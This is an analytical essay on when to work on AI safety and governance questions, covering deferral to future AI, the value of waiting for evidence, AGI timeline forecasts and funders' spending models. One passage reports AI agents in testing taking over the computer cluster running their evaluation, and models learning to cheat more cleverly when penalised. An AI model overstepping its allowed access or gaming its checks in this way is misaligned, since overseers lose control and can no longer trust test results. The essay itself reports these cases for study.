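| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | Basic concepts, and a rough idea of what might happen in the years just after the early period |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |
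| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of self-report from AI | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and which decisions about them will stick |

The entry on space is in tension with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that people should try to influence new space agreements soon, though the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. If diplomats are going to write rules within a year or two, the post's own standard implies that people should work out the content of those rules early, even though the question of how to share out galaxies can wait.

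The post also recommends a low-effort first attempt to answer most of the questions it would defer, in case they cannot wait after all. One reader argued in the comments that this would also help because people who have done some of the work will be better at recognising good work and at automating it, just as it is easier to hire for a job one knows how to do.

Another reader pointed out that the argument applies to strategy because strategy consists almost entirely of thinking. Monitoring for new diseases also takes equipment and time, and building a coalition takes time. An AI system that produces an excellent plan for either in 2031 can't get the laboratories built or the allies won over by 2028. Researchers therefore need to think early about problems whose solutions take a long time to put in place, even if they leave much of the detail for later.

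### How much should the prospect of AI help count?

In a reply to the post, Ord said its argument would succeed if people knew which topics would later receive more than 100 times as much work. Since they don't, he suggested reducing the value of work on a topic by the chance that later AI work will make that earlier work redundant.

Take a question that will matter late in the transition. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI does more than 100 times as much work on it in time, and a 50 percent chance that no appreciable extra work happens. Perhaps the intelligence explosion takes place inside one company that ignores the question, or people need the answer sooner than they expected. If AI does the work, today's contribution is worth less than 1 percent of what it would otherwise have been worth. Its expected value is therefore about half of the original figure:

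0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (less than 0.01) ≈ 0.5

If the chance of AI help is 90 percent, the expected value falls to about a tenth. These are large reductions, but the best project on a late question might easily be more than twice as good as the best project on an early one. In that case, someone who can do the late project should still do it, even after halving its value. Ord concludes that people should consider timing when choosing what to work on, but should not rule out a question just because it is a late one.

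He then asks how a research community should divide its effort. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that doubling the total work on a topic always adds the same amount of value. The benefit of adding a researcher is then inversely proportional to the work already done. If two topics are equally important but one has a 50 percent chance of becoming redundant, that topic should receive half as much total work as the other. One more researcher would then do twice as much good there if the work turned out to be needed, which cancels the 50 percent chance that it won't be. A topic with a 90 percent chance of becoming redundant should receive a tenth as much.

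For example, a community of 16 researchers might face three equally important topics that nobody has studied. If the chances that AI will make the work redundant are 0, 50 and 90 percent, the best division is 10, 5 and 1 researchers, respectively. The last two topics still get more than a third of the effort, which is much more than the minimal hedge that the post recommends. These shares apply to past and new work combined, so a topic that many people have already studied may need no new researchers.

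One of the post's authors accepted the mathematics but questioned two of its inputs. The first is the assumption that work would be equally useful in every scenario. Research on a late question matters mainly if AI help fails to arrive, so people should ask how much leverage they would have in that case. Twice the average leverage would cancel a 50 percent reduction in value, while half the average would bring the value down to a quarter. He was unsure which is more likely. The second input is the chance that AI help arrives in time. People might be able to raise it, and that could be worth more than either kind of research. Ord agreed that this could be important.

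The second consideration is how confident anyone can be that the help will come. The author thinks that more than 90 percent is often reasonable, because an intelligence explosion would make many things so easy that somebody would almost certainly do them. He suggests that people living before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space before anyone reached the Moon. Ord finds it hard to go above 90 percent for more than a few questions, because outsiders may not have access to the best tools, answers may have to come early so that other people have time to get used to them, and AI may become very good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

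Choosing 99 percent rather than 90 cuts the value of work today from about a tenth of the original figure to at most a fiftieth. Ord's doubts seem well founded for questions that require wide agreement or philosophical judgement, because the world's total research capacity is a poor guide to whether the right people will use it on those questions in time. The post's confidence is more convincing for technical questions that many people will have a reason to answer, and for decisions that can wait until long after superintelligence arrives.

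In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that people find some solutions only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. In his example, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, and each needed to see that the other had done so. Eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. AI might compress years of such thinking into days, but people who plan to rely on that are betting that AI will be good at this kind of thinking as well as fast.

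### Waiting for evidence that may not come

People can return to a research question they defer, but waiting for proof that AI is dangerous is riskier because the proof might be a disaster. In the *TIME* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that several of the most fundamental disagreements about AI will probably not be resolved until it is too late to change course. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, though he doesn't claim precision, and thinks that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He concludes that we should pause now.

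If Irving is right, waiting has little option value, as in the version of the government's decision where a year's evidence was right only 60 percent of the time and could not change what the government did. But the lack of better evidence doesn't determine which choice is better. If the danger had only a 20 percent chance of being real, the permanent measure would be worth 0.2 × 100 - 0.8 × 60 = -28, and a government that expected to learn nothing should never adopt it. Irving's case for a pause therefore depends on his estimate of the danger and the downsides of pausing, as well as on his doubts about future evidence.

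*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, acknowledges that concrete evidence may come too late. But it argues that forecasts of human extinction, unlike most forecasts that policymakers use, do not come from a validated method. Governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the public, and the essay argues that they cannot do so with a number that is really a guess.

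This objection is stronger against some measures than others. In the government's case, the permanent measure is better than doing nothing only if the danger is more than 37.5 percent likely to be real. For the measure that can be undone at a loss of 10, that threshold is about 9 percent. Someone who thinks the probability could be anywhere between 10 and 50 percent can therefore support the reversible measure without settling on a number, but would need a narrower estimate to support the permanent one.

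The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared for a sudden danger. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but AI can improve so quickly that governments may not get a long middle period like the one in which people gradually worked out what leaded petrol was doing.

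Scientists often keep quiet until they have strong evidence. Ord thinks this is the wrong norm for AI, because the stakes are very high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. The Safety Report describes two other ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree on safeguards that take effect when particular evidence of danger appears, or developers can be required to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Under the second approach, the model stays unreleased while the evidence is inconclusive, so the company has a reason to pay for the research.

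Waiting does bring some useful evidence. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, described recent examples. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, and other models learned to cheat more cleverly when developers penalised cheating. Nobody making a decision in 2024 could have used the first example.

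Evidence from today's systems may not apply to much stronger ones. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving expects a "phase shift" when models surpass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, models will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors. A safety method could therefore pass every test for years and fail once people can no longer check the results.

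Deferral has this problem too, because people who leave the hardest questions to AI need some way to tell a good answer from one that merely sounds convincing. *Which questions can't we punt?* lists this among the problems to work on now. People can't simply leave the checking to the systems whose answers they doubt.

Christiano's proposal is similar to what the government did when it spent a little on preparations so that it could still act later. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, oversight and risk management to slow down more later. That could preserve more choices than continuing at full speed, but only if people use the time to put these measures in place.

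## How long will the windows stay open?

The window for a given intervention may close years before AGI arrives or some years after, so a foundation cannot tell from a forecast of AGI's arrival how long it has to act.

In *The date of AI Takeover*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date to plan around is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it by much. He thinks this could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI. If it does, a career plan that takes a long time to produce results may produce them too late.

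Influence over the transition will probably fade gradually rather than vanish on one day. The blogger Zvi accepts this in *Quickly, There's No Time* but still finds it useful to speak of a single point. A single date is too crude for choosing between projects, though, because the windows for different interventions close for different reasons.

The window for protecting AI from theft closes early. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, that if companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Better security has to be in place before the method and model exist. The window for helping workers who lose their jobs may close much later, because businesses take time to adopt new technology. Sarma and colleagues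 suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy as they observe changes in employment and productivity, whereas safety and security measures should follow what the models can do. Some windows open only after an incident has changed what voters will accept.

### What the measures of progress show

METR measures a model's time horizon by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. Since 2024, it has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase per year.

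If a model solves nearly every task in the test, the result shows only that its time horizon is at least as long as the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were still improving exponentially on some abilities but did worse where the work required judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

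That weakness matters for forecasts because AI cannot take over research without choosing what to investigate. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, than when it takes a year to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. But METR tested publicly available models, and companies have stronger unreleased ones.

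The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the finding casts more doubt on the speed of some past gains than on the speed of current ones.

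Results from real work are less impressive than those from tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them.

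In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that the popular charts badly overstate what AI can do. He looks at the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, which is shorter than the 50 percent horizon because it requires more reliability. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he puts it at about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

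Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a threefold gap at OpenAI. The full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so models would close it in 20 months if real-world horizons doubled every four months. Naam replies that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October.

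OpenAI's other figures are more favourable to the fast view. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of work stayed similar, the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. A doubling every four months, which would have multiplied it by about 3.4, is consistent with these figures but not established by them. Naam has a good case that current models are less capable at real research than the charts suggest, but a weaker case that they are improving slowly.

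The research group Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, although most benchmarks still favour work that is easy to check. According to Epoch's figures, the best score rose by about 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026. Naam reports that five points have roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. On that conversion, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months.

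METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, based on Anthropic's own version of this index. The score's growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). If the same conversion holds, the doubling time fell from four months to about two. But when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

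People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the change in pace. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That argument is much harder to sustain when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A funder who relies on public models may therefore expect a window to stay open longer than it will.

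How long the speed-up lasts depends partly on its cause. If AI is doing the extra research, better models could speed research up further, whereas an acceleration that comes from spending will end when the money runs out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the disagreement.

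The Indian Express reports a much larger figure from Anthropic, where staff who used the company's strongest internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even if they don't, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the company's progress can speed up by much less.

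### The forecasts side by side

Forecasters give dates from 2027 to the next century, but many are forecasting different things. Lifland and colleagues count an AI researcher as superhuman once a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users about a "weakly general" AI and about a stronger one that must also pass robotics tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts and, separately, "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The oldest figures come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

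| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
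| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| FRI experts, April and May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

FRI's superforecasters gave 2047, assuming, as its experts did, that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median probability of such agreement was 80 percent.

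Two widely quoted warnings from late 2026 are about how long people have left to act, not when AGI will arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, as Common Dreams reported. Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "how humanity acts over the next year" would greatly affect the future, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that models already have the intelligence to surpass people in every field and lack only specialised know-how, experiments and what he called "plumbing". It will be hard to tell afterwards whether either man was right, because nobody can directly observe what a law passed in 2029 would have done if it had been passed in 2027.

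Common Dreams took Wang's post as a response to a claim that an Anthropic mathematician, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The claim was unverified when Wang wrote. By 26 November, Zvi was treating the hypothesis as proved in *AI #196*, and Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds up, it is an extraordinary result, but in the kind of work where answers are easiest to check. It is weaker evidence that models can choose research directions or do the other work that Wang reduces to know-how and plumbing.

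### Why forecasters disagree

Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to definitions. In the AI Impacts survey, the predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task is 69 years earlier than the one for full automation, and rewording a question about the same event can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. They also find that people in the same organisations, with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

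Two forecasts in the table differ by more than their definitions can explain. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. FRI asked its experts about something close to that, and their median date was 2050. The experts answered six months earlier, before METR's report on Anthropic, but that can explain only part of the gap, because in the spring the AI Futures forecasters already expected much earlier dates than FRI's experts did.

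They have also changed their minds quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. One reason for the change was that a new model impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon such a system would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

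By August the group had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace human coders, or whether any finite one would be. They turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and their forecast dates hardly changed. METR's report then came out, and within three months Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

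METR's figures imply that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters admit they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on which trend they extend and whether they include further speed-ups from automation.

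Several of these methods assume that AI's "research taste", its ability to pick good ideas and experiments, will keep improving quickly. METR published its discouraging results on judgement ten days after the forecast. Those results don't refute the forecast, because Anthropic's internal models may be better, but they probably justify less confidence in a 2027 date than the forecasters had.

Sarma and colleagues consider three inputs to forecasts relatively reliable: trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware; the decisions of investors, who have their own money at stake; and the regular relationships researchers have found between the computing power used in training and the resulting model's capability. Benchmarks are less reliable because models often reach the top of a leading one within two years and may have seen the questions in training. Too few AGI forecasts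 have been resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

The more reliable inputs are of little help in estimating when the windows will close. They can support a forecast that the next models will be larger and better, but not that one of them will be able to replace a research staff. Sarma and colleagues put more weight on the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This agreement is evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because people using different methods read the same news and each other's forecasts.

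Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the RAND report's text. Sarma and colleagues supplied the outlines, reviewed the drafts and checked the citations. They corrected references to papers that did not exist and claims that overstated their sources' confidence. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion, but acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. The report's judgements about which signals are reliable are therefore best treated as a summary of other people's research, checked by human experts.

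### What happens after AI can do the research

Even if companies automate AI research in 2027, some windows may stay open for years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

He looks separately at each link in the feedback loop that would drive such an explosion. Recent models have added much more research labour than he expected. Progress then roughly doubled in speed without being held back by a shortage of computing power, which is evidence against the view of economists who expected such a shortage to block any large gain. But as labour becomes plentiful, the supply of chips for experiments could still limit progress. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, a constraint that AI researchers cannot remove by thinking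 faster.

If Davidson's bottlenecks are real, legislators might have several years between automated research and superintelligence. That would help someone negotiating how to share the benefits of superintelligence, but not researchers who want to threaten to refuse to work, because their window closes when companies no longer need them.

### From dates to a decision

To choose between projects, the foundation needs the probability that each will be ready before its own window closes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both of the foundation's projects have the same window:

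| By the end of | Chance that the window has closed |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2028 | 35% |
| 2029 | 46% |
| 2030 | 55% |
| 2031 | 62% |

If the foundation starts in January 2027, the testing office will be ready at the end of that year, when the window will still be open with probability 100 - 20 = 80 percent. The verification technology will be ready at the end of 2030, when that probability will be 100 - 55 = 45 percent. In general, if *F*(*t*) is the probability that the window has closed by time *t*, a project that starts at time *s* and has a lead time *L* finishes before the window closes with probability 1 - *F*(*s* + *L*).

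The two projects have the same expected value if the verification technology would do 80/45, or about 1.8, times as much good as the office if each is ready in time. The foundation may well think the technology would do more good than that, so the long project can be the better choice even though it will probably be late. How much good each does may also depend on how soon AGI arrives.

The calculation assumes that a project finished late is worthless, but if influence fades gradually, a late project may still do some good. If it keeps a fifth of its value, the expected value of the verification technology rises from 45 to 56 percent of what it would be worth if finished on time, and that of the office rises from 80 to 84 percent.

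The foundation also must not treat a forecast of AGI as a forecast of when the window will close. Suppose the percentages in the table were really the chances that companies will have automated AI research by each date, and the window closes a year before they do. The office would then have a 65 percent chance of being in time, and the verification technology would have a 38 percent chance.

The conditions attached to forecasts matter for the same reason. A forecaster might give a 70 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. If the foundation sees a 20 percent chance of a slowdown that would push the date past 2027, the probability to use is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent.

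Now suppose the window is as the table first described it, but the foundation waits until January 2028 to start. The office's chance of being ready in time falls from 80 to 65 percent, and the verification technology's falls from 45 to 38 percent. Each drop equals the chance that the window closes during the year after the project would otherwise have been ready. The office, which is the shorter project, loses more because the window is more likely to close in 2028 than in 2031. If the window were more likely to close in 2031, the verification technology would lose more.

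Shortening a project by a year helps as much as starting it a year earlier. If extra engineers could complete the verification technology in three years instead of four, the chance of it being ready in time would rise from 45 to 54 percent.

A foundation that waits may not notice the risk it took. If it reaches January 2028 and sees that the window is still open, which had an 80 percent chance of happening, the office's chance of being in time is now 65/80, or about 81 percent, and the verification technology's is 38/80, or just under 48 percent. Both figures are slightly higher than they were a year earlier, so the staff could easily conclude that waiting had done no harm and wait again. They would be ignoring the 20 percent chance they took that the window would close during 2027.

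## Which arrival date should a plan assume?

The foundation's calculation assigned each year its own probability that the window would close. Many plans instead assume a single arrival date, usually the one the planner thinks most likely, and this can be a mistake even when the forecast is good. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) examines a forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

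Planners should weight each possible arrival date by its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much a given effort would change the outcome if AGI arrived then. A researcher who thinks AGI is three times as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027, but who could do four times as much good if it arrives in 2027, should give more weight to 2027. A colleague who accepts the same forecast but could do only twice as much good if it arrives in 2027 should give more weight to 2035.

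Uncertainty doesn't entitle people to pick whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

### How leverage changes with the date

Forethought's January 2026 note compares leverage in three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, but gives no probabilities for them. In the 2027 scenario, people have little time to use AI researchers for safety work before superintelligence arrives. In the 2035 scenario, China may be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments will also have had years of experience with AI. In the 2045 scenario, progress after automation is probably slower, so people may have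 time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour.

People who favour concentrating on early dates usually argue that few others are preparing for them and that AI takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon. Forethought accepts both points but notes that people would have more time to build up money, skills and knowledge if AGI came later. Effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the funding for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At 15 percent, its resources would triple in eight years. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to work on the problem, and might have taken the best opportunities.

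Forethought argues that the date also affects how good a future without takeover would be. A later date could improve that future, because if AI progress is hard enough to delay automation, it will probably be slower afterwards too, giving institutions more warning of each problem. But a later date gives China more influence, and it adds years in which someone could engineer a pandemic or great powers could go to war.

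The note's authors, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, each estimated how these effects balance out. They used the four probabilities described earlier, all of which assume that people avoid AI takeover:

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
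| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's first row shows how the risks shift between countries. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of a lead large enough to dominate everyone else and, if that happens, a 22 percent chance that a tiny group seizes power there. She gives China 10 and 50 percent. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 percent. By 2035 she puts the risk of an American coup at 10 percent, but China's chance of dominance rises to 30 percent. The combined risk therefore falls only to about 20 percent.

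Dividing the 2035 product by the 2027 product makes the future without takeover worth 29 percent more in the 2035 scenario by Taylor's estimates and 54 percent more by MacAskill's. Both also rate 2035 well above 2045, though the gap in Taylor's estimates is probably smaller than the note states. Her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which makes 2035 about 75 percent better rather than 93 percent.

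Most of the gain from 2027 to 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection, where the evidence is weakest. Together they raise Taylor's product by 25 percent and MacAskill's by 47 percent, while the first row raises them by only 5 and 8 percent. Taylor calls her numbers in those two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. Before doing the exercise, both thought the future would probably be better on longer timelines. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make 2027 come out best.

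### What this means for researchers and funders

Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario to have equal leverage on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve a larger reduction than that, and should focus on short timelines. They could, for example, write detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques.

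Funders have less reason to focus on 2027, because new organisations take time to grow and train staff. If progress is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. Forethought therefore recommends that they focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

For people trying to improve the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends assuming arrival dates around 2045, because it thinks takeover is less likely on longer timelines. But it doesn't know whether these people's work could achieve more or less by then. Many AI safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and would lose influence if a government or Chinese developers took the lead.

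None of these recommendations accounts for how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher gives the 2027 scenario a 20 percent chance and the 2035 scenario 30 percent, and could cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points in the first and 1 in the second. On Taylor's figures, the dates nearly tie, with 2027 scoring 0.20 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.084 and 2035 scoring 0.30 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.081. On MacAskill's figures, 2035 scores higher, at 0.0204 to 0.0176. If the researcher doubled the probability of 2027 because of METR's report on Anthropic, 2027 would score much higher than 2035 on both sets of figures.

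The passage of time has the opposite effect. When Forethought published its note, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now about one year away, so a researcher who could have cut the risk by 2 points in January may now be able to cut it by only 1.

### Is it safer to prepare too early?

In the debate that Sarma and colleagues describe, some people argue that planners should assume an early date because preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical experts and ways to test and monitor AI, which are useful anyway.

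Opponents reply that money and staff devoted to a speculative danger are unavailable for present ones. Badly designed rules can burden start-ups more than large companies, obstruct open-source development and prevent people from using AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged, so these losses are easy to overlook. Opponents also object that people can justify almost any precaution by citing a sufficiently terrible possibility.

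The two sides mostly have different actions in mind, and Leicht's distinction between preparing people and writing detailed rules helps here too. The case for being early is much stronger for the foundation's testing office, which loses little value if AGI comes late, than for a strict licensing law, which could do harm every year until AGI arrives.

The argument doesn't justify unlimited spending either, because additional precautions usually achieve less than the first ones. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an early arrival that would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody prepared. A programme that costs 5 units and prevents a fifth of the harm has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 20 units. Another programme that costs the same but prevents only half a percent of the harm has an expected benefit of 0.5 units. That is less than its cost, so it isn't worth funding even though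 the disaster would be severe.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Even help for displaced workers requires an early start, because legislators and officials need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining.

### Models of when to spend

Two formal models combine probability with leverage. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with work for AI that arrives "later", in the following 50. As in Ord's calculation, returns are logarithmic, so what matters is the total work people will do before they need the solution. The value of soon-focused work relative to later-focused work is then the product of three ratios:

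(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was much less likely to come soon than later. But by their estimates, extra work to prepare for an early arrival was still worth about three times as much as extra work to prepare for a late one, because later generations would have decades to prepare for a late one.

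Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so if someone raises the total work on a problem by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher as the field grows. With logarithmic returns, that boost is equally valuable whenever people need the solution. A new project therefore adds more value in a smaller field, where it is a larger percentage of the total. By the median estimate, people had done three times as much work for the later case, so the relative value of soon-focused work was 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Later-focused work was thus worth about 1.5 times as much as soon-focused work.

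He expects the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates also varied so much that combining the lowest ones in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. The models are better evidence that neither kind of work is obviously negligible than that one should come first.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much a funder should spend each year if it controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies the probability of that date by the chance that AGI goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes the sum of these products.

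The main inputs were:

- The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20 percent a year at first and by 8.5 percent eventually.
- Doubling a year's spending produces 23 percent more research or 15 percent more influence.
- Influence loses half its value every 2.8 years, and competition eventually makes it 50 times as expensive as in 2015.
- A 2 percent yearly discount allows for other disasters that would make the work useless.
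- The chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. In the middle case it starts at 10 percent.

The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year until 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

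Actual spending was at most 3 percent. The funder spends fastest when the problem is hard and AGI is near, because there is no time to save. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, small sums achieve little at first, so the funder saves until it can spend enough for each extra dollar to achieve much more. A funder with a tenth of the money should save more for the same reason, while one with ten times as much should spend much faster.

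In the model, the best plan is sometimes to bet on a less likely arrival date. Even if AGI will probably arrive around 2050, the funder should spend quickly now when research cannot replace influence and influence is rapidly getting more expensive. If AGI will probably arrive around 2030 but early success is very unlikely, it can be better to save for the chance that AGI comes late.

Cook chose the inputs himself and says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." When he drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best fixed spending rate was only 4 to 6 percent a year. The best two-stage plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These results support spending more than 3 percent a year, but give little support to the highest rates in the table.

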